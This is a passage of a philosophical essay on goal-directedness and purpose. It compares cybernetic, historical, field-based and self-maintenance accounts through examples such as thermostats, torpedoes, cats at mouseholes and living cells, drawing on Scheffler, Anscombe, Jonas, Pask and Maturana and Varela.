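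One can make the second condition stricter by asking why a system has its mechanism. An engineer wired the thermostat as he did because such wiring keeps rooms warm, and natural selection preserved the bacterium's way of swimming because it led earlier bacteria to food. No such history explains why a pendulum's bob falls towards its resting point. The stricter condition gives the intended results for the pendulum, the planet, the thermostat, the torpedo and the bacterium. A compass needle would count, because a compass-maker mounts it on a pivot so that it will swing north, but a splinter of magnetic ore that happened to hang freely in a cave would not. A thermostat that came together by chance would also have no goal, however well it kept a cave warm. Perry thought that a mechanism's origin was irrelevant, and an observer who measured only what the designed and accidental thermostats did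 would agree with him.

One of Wright's own examples also fits badly with the historical reading. Okasha reports that Wright discussed freshwater plankton that move up and down during the day. Wright argued that experiments with artificial lights can establish that the goal of this movement is to keep the light around the plankton roughly constant. He thought its function was to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha corrects the biology, since the movement probably helps the plankton avoid predators, but accepts that a goal and a function can differ in this way. If the plankton move as they do because their ancestors escaped from fish, the historical reading makes escape the goal. Constant light is the goal only if "because" refers to what controls the movement now, and under that reading the pendulum also counts as goal-directed.

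### Guidance by an external field

The biologist Daniel McShea and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock look for the source of direction outside the system. In *Upper-directed systems*, McShea (2012) proposed that food-seeking organisms, thermostats, torpedoes and other apparently goal-directed systems share one organisation, in which an entity moves within a larger structure that directs it. He and Babcock call this structure a field. In *An externalist teleology*, Babcock and McShea (2021) explain that the torpedo's field is the sound spreading through the water from the ship. If a current drags the torpedo off course, it is still surrounded by sound and can turn back, which explains its persistence. It can also start from any point within range, which explains its plasticity. For the bacterium, the field is the chemical gradient around its food.

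They use "field" broadly. A balloon's wall is a field for the gas molecules inside it, even though it affects them only on contact. The field must be larger than the entity and surround it. When one billiard ball hits another, they call this lateral direction, which does not produce persistence and plasticity.

Babcock and McShea accept the objection that the torpedo's insides must matter, since a log in the same water does not follow the ship, but they distinguish mechanism from guidance. The torpedo's electronics enable it to turn, but only the sound carries information about where the ship is. They apply the same distinction to a young sunflower following the sun. Its genes and growth mechanisms are necessary, but its daily movement from east to west stopped in greenhouse experiments with a fixed light. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) makes a similar concession about a dung beetle,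 which will move away from a dung pile wherever it starts, but could not do so without its eyes and nerves.

This is a fair account of how a system finds its direction, but it doesn't explain what sets the system's goal. Two thermostats in the same cold room are surrounded by the same air, but if one is set to 15 degrees and the other to 25, only one may start its furnace. Babcock and McShea consider a related case, an organism that moves towards light at one stage of its life and away from it at another because a genetic switch has changed. They reply that two systems are involved, with the light directing the organism's movement and some larger field within the body probably directing the switch. That may explain why the switch changed, but not how the same light can lead the organism in opposite directions, unless the state of the switch helps to determine the goal. Similarly, an engineer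 can learn from the field where the torpedo will find the ship, but has to look at the circuits to learn whether the torpedo will approach the ship or avoid it.

They also stretch the word "external" when they discuss embryos. Genes are the usual candidate for an internal guide to development. Babcock and McShea argue that genes inside single cells contain no map of the whole body, and that chemical gradients across the embryo guide the cells to their places. These gradients are inside the embryo but outside the cells, so "external" here means external to the part being guided. A defender of internal guidance could accept the biology and still say that the embryo guides itself. Babcock and McShea answer that natural selection shaped the gradients, and that selection comes from the surroundings. But this is a claim about how embryos came to have such gradients, whereas the torpedo's field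 was supposed to guide it as it moved.

Field theory counts a wide range of systems as goal-directed. Its proponents wrote in an essay for the magazine Aeon, excerpted on the website (Roughly) Daily, that it "even explains falling rocks". The compass needle must be at least as good a candidate, since the Earth's magnetic field also guides the sea turtles that Babcock and McShea use as an example. In *Freedom and purpose in biology*, McShea (2016) argues that goal-directed behaviour arises when an entity is partly free to wander and partly directed by its field, which gives a way of ranking such cases. A turtle can swim anywhere and still tends to return to its course, whereas the needle can only turn on its pivot, so it would presumably rank low.

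Babcock and McShea say they are describing a regularity in how goal-directed systems work, not offering necessary and sufficient conditions, so a single counterexample does not refute their account. But they still rely on persistence and plasticity to identify those systems, which means that a marble in a bowl counts as goal-directed. They seem willing to accept this. McShea and Babcock argue elsewhere against reserving teleology for living things or for systems able to intend, seek or prefer.

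### The six cases compared

The table shows the verdict that each account most naturally supports. For Nagel and Wright, this is the verdict they intended, setting aside the objection that their conditions do not imply it.

| Account | Needle | Pendulum | Planet | Thermostat | Torpedo | Bacterium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenblueth and Wiener, 1950 | Yes | Probably | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
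| Feedback with separate energy | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sommerhoff | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Braithwaite's plasticity | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nagel | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wright, historical reading | If made as a compass | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Babcock and McShea | Probably | Probably | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All seven views count the thermostat, the torpedo and the bacterium as goal-directed, and none attributes to the planet the goal of keeping its orbit. Agreement is weaker outside this family of views. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama base goals on the way an organism maintains itself. Their account fits the bacterium, which has to eat, but not the torpedo, which does not maintain itself and is destroyed when it reaches its goal.

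Whether the needle and the pendulum are goal-directed remains in dispute, and more facts about them would not settle it, since everyone agrees about how they move and why. Okasha observes that Nagel and Mayr both assumed they already knew which processes were goal-directed, apart from a few hard cases, and tested their definitions against that list. He doubts that this assumption is justified, partly because biologists do not use "goal-directed" as a technical term. If he is right, there may be no single property that separates the torpedo from the needle, but several, such as a separate energy supply, an adjustable reference value and a history of design or selection, and each definition requires one or two of them.

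## Intention and behaviour directed to a goal

An engineer can call a torpedo goal-directed without supposing that it intends to sink a ship. Writers often put this by calling cybernetic purpose "non-intentional", but the word can deny at least three different things:

1. There is no conscious plan. The system is not aware of an aim or of steps that would lead to it.
2. There is no representation of the goal. Nothing inside the system stands for the state it tends to reach.
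3. There is no aboutness. None of the system's states is about anything, whether its goal or something else.

A representation is about whatever it represents, so a system without aboutness cannot represent its goal, and it can hardly plan to reach a goal it does not represent. But a system can lack a conscious plan, or a representation of its goal, and still have states that are about something. A woman who drives home by her usual route while rehearsing a speech may have no conscious plan for the journey, but something in her brain presumably represents the way home. A frog might have a state that is about the fly in front of it but none that represents having eaten the fly.

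Philosophers use the word "intentionality" to mean aboutness. In 1874 Franz Brentano proposed it as the mark that separates mental phenomena from physical ones. Roderick Chisholm's 1957 chapter *Intentional Inexistence* quotes Brentano's description of it as "direction upon an object (which is not here to be understood as a reality)". Chisholm turned the part in brackets into a test for sentences. "Diogenes looked for an honest man" does not imply that any honest men exist, or that none do, whereas "Diogenes sat in a tub" implies that there was a tub. A theory of purpose has to allow that people can look for things that do not exist.

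### What the 1943 definition leaves open

Rosenblueth and colleagues' definition does not mention plans, representations or aboutness, but it does not rule them out. One can define an equilateral triangle by its equal sides alone, for example, even though its angles are also equal.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" implies that purposeful behaviour does not require conscious planning, because it counts a target-seeking torpedo as purposeful and nobody thinks a torpedo consciously plans anything. Purposeful behaviour can still be conscious, as when a person lifts a glass of water and is aware of doing so.

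Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow left the other two questions open, because whether a torpedo's circuits represent a ship depends on the torpedo's internal organisation, which their method ignores. Someone could accept their whole classification and still argue either that every system capable of teleological behaviour must contain a representation of its goal, or that none of the machines contains one.

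### Taylor's desire and belief

Rosenblueth and Wiener complained in 1950 that Taylor had criticised their idea of purpose without offering his own. In his rejoinder, Taylor granted that the complaint was fair. He then proposed that behaviour has a purpose when the agent desires some goal and believes that the behaviour will help to bring it about. For example, a man walks to the kitchen because he wants an apple and believes there is one in the bowl.

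He need not be thinking of the desire or the belief as he walks. Taylor's example of a tacit belief is a man whose chair collapses under him. The man had believed the chair would hold him, although he had not thought about it. Taylor said the same applies to desires.

Taylor agreed with his opponents that behaviour can have a purpose without a conscious plan. He disagreed with them about aboutness, meaning that a belief is about something and a desire is for something. His account deals well with mistakes. If a man goes to the kitchen for an apple after someone has eaten the last one, his purpose is still to get an apple, and his false belief that one is there explains why he went.

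But allowing tacit beliefs makes it harder to exclude machines. The man whose chair broke had sat down without testing it and was presumably surprised. If sitting down was enough to show that he believed the chair would hold, a torpedo that turns left seems to believe, just as tacitly, that the turn will bring it closer to the ship. If belief also requires a capacity for surprise, Taylor needs to explain what counts as surprise in a cat and why a large error signal in a torpedo does not.

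### The empty mousehole

The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised two difficulties for the feedback account in *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959). One concerns a goal-object that is missing, and his example is a cat waiting at an empty mousehole. The argument runs as follows:

1. According to the feedback account, behaviour is directed to a goal only if signals from the goal help to direct it.
2. An object that is not there cannot send signals.
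3. A cat crouching at a mousehole is waiting to catch a mouse, even if the hole is empty.
4. When the hole is empty, there is no mouse there to send signals.

It follows that the cat's behaviour is directed to a goal without any signals from the goal, so the account is wrong.

The premise about signals comes from Rosenblueth and colleagues, but they required such signals only "at some time", which gives them a partial defence. The cat may have seen a mouse run into the hole an hour ago, and the mouse may have since left by another exit. But a cat may also wait beside a hole that a plumber made last week and no mouse has ever used.

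The cat is ready to pounce, and it takes much less interest in the bath's plughole than in this hole. Both facts are hard to explain if one rejects the third premise and says that the cat is only watching a hole and that its owner has imagined the rest.

The argument is a stronger objection to the narrow term "teleological" than to the broad definition of purposeful behaviour. An observer can still interpret the cat's behaviour as directed to a final condition, having a mouse between its paws, because that condition need never be fulfilled. But teleological behaviour is controlled by the difference between the present state and the goal. If that difference is the distance from the cat to the mouse, it does not exist when there is no mouse, and so cannot control the cat's behaviour.

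### One hunt, several goals

Scheffler's other difficulty is that a single course of behaviour may fit several goals:

1. Suppose that a system's goal is whatever final condition its behaviour is suited to reach.
2. The same behaviour can be suited to reach several such conditions.
3. The system may be pursuing only one of them.

If so, the fit between behaviour and outcome does not determine the goal.

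Suppose a farm cat hunts mice in a barn. By hunting, the cat catches mice and fills its stomach, but it also protects the farmer's grain and earns a saucer of milk. An observer could interpret the hunt as directed to any of these results. The farmer may well keep the cat to protect the grain, but hardly anyone would say the cat is trying to protect it.

Experiments can rule out some candidate goals. If the cat hunts just as keenly in a barn without grain, protecting grain is not its goal, and if it goes on hunting after the farmer stops the milk, it was probably not hunting for the milk. Powers's test for a controlled variable works in a similar way. But experiments cannot show which of two results is the goal if neither can occur without the other. When a child catches a butterfly in a jar, the butterfly loses its freedom. The child wanted to have the butterfly and may be sorry that it is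 no longer free. Which result was her goal depends on how she thought about the outcome, which is a matter of aboutness.

### An internal reference value

Powers could answer the problem of the empty mousehole because he located the goal inside the system. He wrote that the behaviour of natural systems "is not a show put on for the benefit of an observer". On his view, the cat compares the quiet hole it senses with a reference value, such as the sight of a mouse within reach. The difference between the two exists whether or not there is a mouse. The feedback account can drop "signals from the goal" without important loss, because signals from the surroundings are enough.

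*Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* supports this by noting that meat pellets reinforce a hungry rat's behaviour but not a well-fed rat's, so the pellets alone do not determine what the rat does next. Similarly, a cat that has just eaten may walk away from the hole.

The idea of an internal reference value also helps clarify the example of the farm cat. The cat senses mice and milk, but probably nothing that indicates whether the grain is safe, so it cannot be controlling the grain's safety.

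Waiting by a mouse hole is odd behaviour for a feedback loop, because sitting still does not bring the sight of a mouse any closer. One could say that the cat is controlling its position beside the hole, and if someone carries it across the room, it may well come back. That would show that the cat is keeping near the hole, but not that it does so to catch a mouse. In Powers's hierarchy, a higher system for catching mice could set the reference value for position, but that would need separate evidence.

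The reference value may also specify only something small that moves and squeaks, rather than a mouse, in which case a clockwork toy will satisfy it. Such a reference value is enough to explain why the cat waits, but most people mean more than that when they say that the cat is after a mouse.

### Learning from past success

Another reply is that the cat waits because waiting at holes has worked before. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* explains much human action in this way, including the walk that Aristotle's man takes for his health. A prisoner planning an escape compares his cell with a picture of life outside drawn from earlier experience. Neither explanation depends on a missing object or an event that has not happened.

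Von Glasersfeld adds that an action can "work" only for someone who prefers some results to others. A toddler who did not mind blisters would have no reason to stay away from a hot stove. This also helps with Scheffler's second difficulty, because only some of the results of the cat's earlier hunts will have made it more likely to hunt again.

However, an animal can sometimes learn from success without representing the goal. A reward might only strengthen the habit of sitting beside holes, so that the sight of a hole makes the cat sit down without any representation of a mouse. In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson found a way to tell these possibilities apart. They trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them another kind free. They then made the rats ill after they ate one of the two kinds, and later tested them with the lever when it no longer delivered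 food. Rats pressed less if they had been made ill after eating the kind they had worked for.

The rats received no pellets during the test, so they could not have learned then that pressing led to something nasty. They must have combined what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the food. This is good evidence that they represented the outcome. Adams later found that rats with much more training kept pressing anyway, so the same movement can depend on a representation of its result early in training and become a habit later.

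Past success cannot explain why people pursue something nobody has ever obtained, such as the philosopher's stone, which alchemists sought for centuries. Von Glasersfeld accepted that his analysis left out the creativity with which living things tackle new problems, and thought a fuller account would have to include inventing and testing new ideas.

### Boden's internal models

Margaret Boden argued that a purely physical system can have states that are about things. In *Intentionality and Physical Systems*, Boden (1970) rejected the view, held by many philosophers, that an action appropriately explained in psychological terms can't also have an adequate physical explanation. She thought that one cannot translate a description of what someone wants into a description of their nerves, but that the wanting still depends entirely on physical processes.

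Colby (1973), in *Book Review*, gives the main idea of *Purposive Explanation in Psychology* (1972). The goal-state does not yet exist and so cannot determine behaviour, but the system's concept or model of it can. Colby thought that taking computer models as the key analogy made this clear. For instance, a chess program can contain a description of checkmate and use it to choose moves in a game that it goes on to lose.

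Boden cited Kenneth Craik, who had suggested in 1943 that an organism might carry a small-scale model of the world in its head and try out possible actions on it. Such a model can be wrong. The cat at the empty hole may be waiting because its model has a mouse behind the wall. Since the model includes a mouse and no grain, it also shows which result of the hunt is the goal.

This is the best of the three replies because it explains both of Scheffler's cases in the same way, but it departs furthest from the 1943 method. Whether a cat contains a model, and what the model includes, are questions about its inner organisation, though experiments like the one with the rats can provide indirect evidence. Boden's reply also concedes a good deal to Taylor, because a model that can be false and that guides action functions much like a belief. She disagreed with the many philosophers who thought that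 no purely physical system could have such a thing.

It remains unclear what makes a model about one thing and not another. If a cat's model responds equally to mice, voles and clockwork toys, saying that the cat contains a model does not explain why the model represents a mouse, or why the cat is mistaken when it pounces on the toy.

### Asking "why?"

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe proposed that an action is intentional if a certain sense of the question "why?" applies to it, the sense in which an answer gives a reason for acting. Someone who says he knocked a cup off a table to get attention gives a reason, whereas someone who says he did it because a face at the window made him jump gives only a cause. A person can also reject the question by replying, "I wasn't aware that I was doing that."

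In Anscombe's best-known example, a man is pumping water into the cistern of a house, and someone has poisoned the water. By moving his arm up and down, he works the pump, fills the cistern and poisons the people in the house. If he knows nothing of the poison, he is filling the cistern intentionally but not poisoning anyone intentionally. Scheffler's problem of several goals therefore has an answer in this case, because the man's reasons distinguish the results he is pursuing from the others.

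The man also knows, without having to watch his arm, that he is pumping. Anscombe called this knowledge without observation. Taylor had similarly noted in 1950 that people do not have to observe their own behaviour to find out what their purposes are. Such knowledge can fail, as it did for the patients who denied having moved when a surgeon had caused their movements, but Anscombe needed it to be gained differently from an onlooker's knowledge, not to be infallible.

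She illustrated a further difference with a shopping list. A man shops with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man comes home with margarine when the list has "butter" on it, the mistake is in what he did, and he can't correct it by changing the list. If the detective has written "butter", the mistake is in the detective's record.

A thermostat's dial is like the shopping list, because when the room does not match the setting, the mechanism changes the room, not the setting. In other ways, a thermostat falls well short of the man at the pump. It has information about the room's temperature only because it has a sensor, and none about what it is doing. If someone cuts the cable to the furnace, the switch stays closed just as it would on a very cold day. An engineer could add a second sensor to check the furnace, but that would be a form of observation.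 The engineer could also feed the furnace command back into the thermostat, which would give it information about its own output without sensing.

Even if the thermostat had a screen that displayed "The room is at 18 degrees", it would still have no reason for starting the furnace. The message would state what caused the furnace to start, much as the face at the window caused the man to jump. "So that the children are warm" would be a reason, but it is the householder's, and the thermostat would work the same way in an empty house.

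Anscombe held that animals can have intentions without being able to express them, and she used the example of a cat stalking a bird. So the cat's inability to express an intention doesn't put it in the same class as the thermostat. In *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, Butterfill (2001) distinguishes actions people perform because they are aware of reasons for them from actions done without any awareness of reasons, and argues that the two need different kinds of explanation. The man at the pump is an example of the first kind, and a cat's hunting may be an example of the second.

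### Teleonomy

Biologists needed a way to describe behaviour directed to an end without implying that anyone intended it. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* quotes Colin Pittendrigh, who recalled in 1958 that biologists were for a while prepared to say that a turtle "came ashore and laid its eggs", but not that it came ashore to lay them, because this seemed to commit them to final causes. Pittendrigh thought that they were confusing a description of the turtle's behaviour with a theory about what caused it. He proposed the word "teleonomic" for all systems directed to an end, so that biologists could describe them this way without accepting final causes.

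Ernst Mayr adopted the word in 1965 but restricted it to systems that operate "on the basis of a program of coded information". He later used the wood thrush to show what biologists lose if they avoid the language of ends. A biologist can say that the thrush migrates in autumn "in order to escape" the northern winter, or that it migrates "and thereby escapes" the winter. Mayr preferred the first version because it indicates that a program governs the migration, whereas the second would also be true if the thrush had been blown south by accident.

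Von Glasersfeld thought Mayr's definition of teleonomy avoided placing causes in the future, because the genetic program exists inside the bird before it migrates. But he objected that behaviour fixed by genes could not also be the result of learning. This is a weak objection to Mayr, who allowed learning to modify the program. Von Glasersfeld had a better case against Jacques Monod, who in 1970 applied the word to objects "endowed with a purpose or project" and so brought back the ambiguity Pittendrigh had wanted to remove.

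Biologists can call a process teleonomic without implying a conscious plan. A thrush can migrate in order to escape the winter even if it has never experienced one and has no idea that one is coming. Calling the migration teleonomic leaves open whether the bird has states that are about anything. It may well recognise landmarks, and Mayr's program could operate partly through what the bird perceives. The philosopher David Hull joked in 1982 that biologists had stopped apologising for teleological language and that renaming it "teleonomy" was their only concession to its disreputable past. The joke is slightly unfair to Pittendrigh, because a new name can stop people from drawing a false conclusion even though it does not explain how the turtle finds the beach.

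### A person, a cat and a torpedo

Suppose a policewoman is chasing a thief, a cat is chasing a mouse, and a torpedo is following the sound of a ship's propellers. All three change direction when their targets do, and each counts as purposeful and teleological in the 1943 sense. The table shows which of the three denials are true of each.

| | No conscious plan | No representation of the goal | No aboutness |
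|---|---|---|---|
| Policewoman | False | False | False |
| Cat | Probably true | Probably false | Almost certainly false |
| Torpedo | True | True of reaching the ship | True by Brentano's standard |

The differences are easier to see when the target disappears. The thief runs into a shop and leaves by the back door. The policewoman searches the shop, asks the owner where he went and radios a colleague to watch the next street. She has a plan, can say what it is for, and represents an arrest that has not happened. Her belief that the thief is still in the shop is about him even though it is false. She might also act on purpose without any conscious plan, for example when braking for a pedestrian.

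A mouse chased by a cat runs into a hole and leaves by another exit, and the cat sits down to wait. The cat's behaviour now depends on a mouse that it can't see, hear or catch. This is hard to explain unless something in the cat represents the mouse or catching it. The cat might instead be waiting out of habit. The experiments with rats show how one could test for this, but they can't prove anything about cats. Even if the waiting is a habit, the cat's perception during the chase was about the mouse. Nothing indicates that the cat considered any steps in advance, but nobody knows enough about the experience of cats to be sure.

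The torpedo steers by keeping the difference in loudness between its two sides at zero. If the ship stops its engines, the difference is zero because there is no sound, so the torpedo has no error to correct and runs straight on, exactly as it would if the ship were dead ahead. Nothing inside it distinguishes a ship it is about to hit from one it has lost, so it does not represent reaching the ship. Its microphone signals vary with the direction of a sound, but they are "about" the sound only in the sense that a compass needle is "about" north. By Brentano's standard, a state must be able to concern something that is not there, and no state of this torpedo concerns the missing ship once the sound stops. An engineer could add a routine that made the torpedo circle whenever the sound fell below a certain level. It would then search for a lost target, in a sense, but any loud enough noise would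 stop it circling.

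## Having a purpose and serving a purpose

In *A Critique of Cybernetics*, Hans Jonas objected to defining a goal as a "final condition" and accused the cyberneticists of confusing serving a purpose with having one. When a torpedo misses its target, the navy that fired it has failed to get what it wanted, but Jonas thought that the torpedo itself had not failed to get anything.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow compared a patient with purpose tremor to a machine whose feedback makes it overshoot. Jonas replied that the patient who spills the water fails to achieve his own goal and is still thirsty, whereas a machine that misses its target fails to achieve ours and is no worse off.

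### What a sensor and a motor lack

Jonas imagined a torpedo steered by a human pilot. The purpose is the pilot's, and the torpedo is her instrument. He then replaced her with a regulator that receives signals from a sensor and sends commands to the rudder. Rosenblueth and Wiener had made a similar substitution in their example of a car pursuing a man, and thought it made no important difference to an analysis of the car's behaviour. Jonas thought it determined whether the vehicle had a purpose. He saw no reason why installing a regulator, one more mechanical part as liable to run down as the rest, should give the whole torpedo a purpose. The purpose still belongs to the people who use the torpedo.

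Jonas argued that the regulator has no needs. Like any machine, it remains the same machine whether it is running or idle, whereas an animal's body is always breaking down, and the animal stays alive only by replacing what it loses with material from outside. The animal does not depend on any particular piece of matter, but it always needs more, a combination Jonas called "needful freedom". Animals feel their needs as hunger, fear and desire, and he held that these feelings turn things in the surroundings into goals. Information from the senses can't do this alone, since a glass of water looks much the same to a thirsty man as to one who has just had a drink.

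His argument can be set out as follows:

1. A goal is a thing's own only if it matters to that thing whether it reaches the goal.
2. This can matter to a thing only if the thing has needs.
3. Only something that must keep renewing itself in order to exist has needs.
4. Connecting a sensor to a motor by feedback does not produce something that must keep renewing itself.
5. Feedback alone therefore does not give a machine goals of its own.

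The conclusion leaves room for a machine that did have to renew itself. Jonas went further and thought that no mechanistic account could explain need or concern. In another essay he imagined an observer who knew all the laws of physics and nothing else, and who would see matter passing through an organism but would not recognise the organism as an individual. People do, he thought, because they are alive themselves and know what that is like. Rosenblueth and colleagues had also appealed to people's experience of themselves, but never to decide which things have purposes.

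A cyberneticist can reply that the first premise is irrelevant, because the 1943 definition does not require that reaching the ship matter to the torpedo. This is a good defence of the definition. However, cyberneticists also wanted to explain human and animal purpose, and a description that fits the patient and the machine equally well does not explain why failure is a misfortune for the patient but not for the machine.

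### Goals that came from somewhere else

Another cybernetic reply is that a system can currently have a goal, regardless of who put it there. Suppose a navy moors a homing torpedo to the seabed and sets it to launch when it detects the sound of propellers. A month after the war ends, it launches at a ferry. The navy no longer exists and nobody wants the ferry to sink, but the torpedo still turns whenever the ferry turns. Its pursuit of the ferry therefore cannot consist in carrying out anyone's present wishes.

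Organisms did not choose their basic goals either. People evolved thirst through natural selection, because ancestors who drank enough water survived to have children. If a goal that came from somewhere else cannot be one's own, then the patient's goal of drinking is not his own.

Jonas could answer that natural selection has no purposes, so thirst, unlike the torpedo's steering, does not serve anyone else's purpose. That answer does not cover domestic animals. Farmers bred collies to round up sheep for them, but a collie shut in a yard within earshot of a flock may be frustrated whether or not the farmer cares. People can therefore deliberately breed a goal into an animal, and the goal will still be the animal's own.

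The cyberneticists are right, then, that something designed can still have a goal. But none of Jonas's four premises is about origins. He can accept that the collie has a goal of its own and the torpedo does not, because it matters to the collie whether it reaches the sheep.

### Pask's distinction

In 1969 the British cybernetician Gordon Pask distinguished between a purpose *for* a system and a purpose *in* it. A purpose for a system is what somebody wants from it, while a purpose in a system is the goal its own operation is directed towards. In a simple feedback device, that goal is the state set by the reference value.

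The purpose a device has can be achieved when the purpose it serves is not, and vice versa. Suppose a woman goes away for the winter and sets her thermostat to 12 degrees to stop the pipes from freezing. The thermostat serves the purpose of protecting the pipes, but the purpose it has is to maintain a reading of 12. If the pipes in an unheated loft burst while the hall stays at 12, the thermostat's purpose is achieved but the woman's is not. If the furnace breaks down in a mild winter, the hall may fall to 8 degrees and the pipes survive, so her purpose is achieved but the thermostat's is not.

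A navy testing a new decoy may fire a torpedo with a dummy warhead and hope that it misses the ship. The torpedo then serves the purpose of testing the decoy, but the purpose it has is the same as in wartime, to keep the sound it picks up equally loud on both sides. Its circuits work exactly as they would if the navy wanted a hit.

Pask's distinction lets cyberneticists say clearly how a goal can belong to a machine and not only to its user. It does not answer Jonas, because a purpose can be *in* a thermostat without mattering to it. If the hall stays at 8 degrees, the woman may have to pay a plumber, but the thermostat loses nothing. Von Glasersfeld had a similar worry in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*. He suspected that the word "teleology" had become ambiguous once Wiener used it for missile-steering mechanisms, because a device's instrumental purpose seemed different from the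 purposes that earlier philosophers had found in nature.

### Machines that make themselves

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela distinguish organisms from other machines by what each produces. In *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980), they call a machine autopoietic, or self-producing, if it is a network of processes that produces components that both regenerate the network and set the machine apart as a unit in space. A living cell, for example, makes the enzymes that run its chemistry, and that chemistry makes more enzymes and the membrane that holds them together. A car is not autopoietic, because processes independent of its operation produce its parts. Maturana and Varela call such machines allopoietic, meaning that they produce something other than themselves.

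An autopoietic machine is also homeostatic, but it holds its own organisation constant. A thermostat keeps a temperature steady, whereas a cell keeps the same pattern of production going while replacing the molecules that carry it out. Maturana and Varela think that any physical system organised like this is alive, and they dismiss the idea that people could never build one.

Maturana and Varela write that living systems "are purposeless systems", so in their view a cell does not have the purpose of keeping itself going. They argue that a machine's organisation consists only of relations between its components and rules for how these interact and change. Each state arises from the conditions before it. A biologist who says that a cell builds a membrane in order to survive is explaining an earlier state by a later one, which she can do because she considers both states together, as the cell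 does not.

This is a good objection to explaining the present by the future, but it proves less than they claim. A thermostat's reference value is a present setting that affects every correction, and an engineer who ignored it could not predict when the furnace would start. So at least some talk of goals refers to something operating in the machine.

Maturana and Varela also point out that an autopoietic machine can be a component of a larger system without changing its own organisation. Yeast, for example, raises dough for a baker while producing more yeast. If yeast can have purposes at all, this shows that something can serve somebody else's purpose and still have its own.

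### Goals from self-maintenance

Varela later changed his mind. Inspired by Jonas, he and Andreas Weber argued in a 2002 article, published after Varela's death, that life has intrinsic teleology. In *On the naturalisation of teleology*, García-Valdecasas (2021) reports some consensus that this view broke with the principles of the original theory.

Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, welcomed the change but thought self-production was not enough to explain it. A cell either keeps its organisation or loses it, so by that standard a starving cell and a well-fed one are doing equally well until one of them dies. He therefore added a requirement he called adaptivity, a system's capacity to regulate itself according to whether it is approaching the limits of what it can survive.

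To see the difference, let *m* be the margin between a cell's present state and the nearest state that would kill it. Self-production requires only that

*m* > 0.

Adaptivity also requires that, when *m* is small and shrinking, the cell respond to the trend in a way that tends to make *m* grow again. For an adaptive cell, conditions can be better or worse while it is still alive.

Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio developed a related view, the organisational account, in which a part's effects help to explain why the part still exists. A heart pumps blood, the blood keeps the body alive, and the living body maintains the heart. Daniel Nicholson drew the corresponding contrast between organisms and artefacts in 2013. According to López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) in *A Matter of Time*, he argued that a hammer or a thermostat has an external end because a designer or user gives it its function,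 while an organism's end is internal because its parts help to maintain the system that lets them keep working.

López-Díaz and Gershenson's restatement of this approach stresses time. The structures that control a cell's chemistry act, decay and undergo repair at different rates. A snapshot could show that an enzyme is present but not whether the cell will replace it. They distinguish four properties that other writers often run together:

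- **Autonomy** is the regeneration, from within, of the structures that make the system's processes possible, using matter from outside.
- **Goal-directedness** is maintenance biased towards keeping the system viable.
- **Agency** begins when the system also adjusts its dealings with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen.
- **Open-endedness** is the ability to rebuild the variables and norms that determine what future survival requires.

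They use "goal-directedness" in a much narrower sense than the usual one, which includes torpedoes. They observe that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all behave in stable or recurrent ways, but the norms governing their persistence have different origins. If identifying a state that a system prefers were enough to establish agency, the concept would no longer distinguish between norms that come from within the system and norms that a user imposes.

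López-Díaz and Gershenson want investigators to specify which organisation and which interventions would count for or against each claim that something is an agent. They don't treat agency as something life mysteriously confers, and they deny that internal purpose alone distinguishes every organism from every possible machine. Their position is more cautious than Jonas's and makes the theory easier to test, though the measures they propose are provisional.

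### The circle and the candle

The best objection to deriving goals from self-maintenance is that a process can keep itself going without being directed at anything. Villalobos and Ward (2015) raise this objection in *Living Systems* against Evan Thompson and others who think an organism's circular organisation gives it a point of view from which some things are good and others bad. What an animal senses and how it moves depend on each other. An observer can start describing this loop with the senses or with the muscles, and nothing in the loop makes either the correct place to start. Villalobos and Ward compare the loop to a circle, which, unlike an arrow, doesn't begin, end or point anywhere.

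The comparison overlooks a difference between the parts of a feedback loop. The loop has no natural starting point, but it holds one quantity nearly steady by varying another, as the proportional heater did with the room's temperature by varying its own output. An investigator can therefore find out which quantity the loop controls, as Powers did with the bars of light. This is enough for what Pask called a purpose in the system, but it is not enough for anything to matter to the system.

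Villalobos and Ward's example of a candle flame is harder to answer. The flame's heat melts wax, which rises up the wick and burns, keeping the flame alight. The flame needs some features of its surroundings, such as oxygen, but not others, such as argon. Thompson argued that sugar has value for a bacterium because of the bacterium's metabolism, although being food is not a property of the sugar molecule itself. By the same reasoning, oxygen should have value for the flame, but nobody supposes that a flame seeks oxygen.

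Di Paolo's idea of adaptivity provides a partial reply. As the oxygen runs out, the flame shrinks, but it has no mechanism for responding to the danger. A bacterium changes how it swims when conditions get worse. A thermostat also responds to changes, but its responses do not maintain the thermostat. Someone could say that a system has goals of its own only if its corrections maintain the system that makes them. This criterion requires both feedback and self-maintenance, so it would exclude the candle and the thermostat.

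Even so, the condition doesn't explain why continuing to exist is good for the bacterium. García-Valdecasas complains that theories of this kind fail to identify a beneficiary, someone or something that the work is good for. He also points out that autocatalysis, in which a reaction's products speed up the reaction, has the defining features of autopoiesis without being directed to an end. Such processes tend to destroy the conditions they depend on, much as a candle uses up its wax.

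García-Valdecasas prefers teleodynamics, a theory in which several self-organising processes are linked so that each restrains the others' tendency to run down. In a model by the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, an autocatalytic reaction also makes pieces that assemble into a shell around it. The shell stops the reaction before it has used up its materials. If the shell breaks, the reaction starts again and can build another. The model explains how chemistry could begin to protect the conditions it needs to continue, but it is still not clear that the shell's repair matters to anything.

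Much of the disagreement comes from two senses of "need". A candle needs oxygen in the sense that it will go out without it. The patient needs water in that sense too, but he also feels thirsty and minds when he spills it. Biological theories explain the first kind of need quite well. Jonas's first premise concerns what matters to a thing, and only a felt need clearly meets it. Villalobos and Ward allow that writers might find other grounds for attributing purposes to living things. Feeling is a strong candidate for such grounds in people and other mammals.

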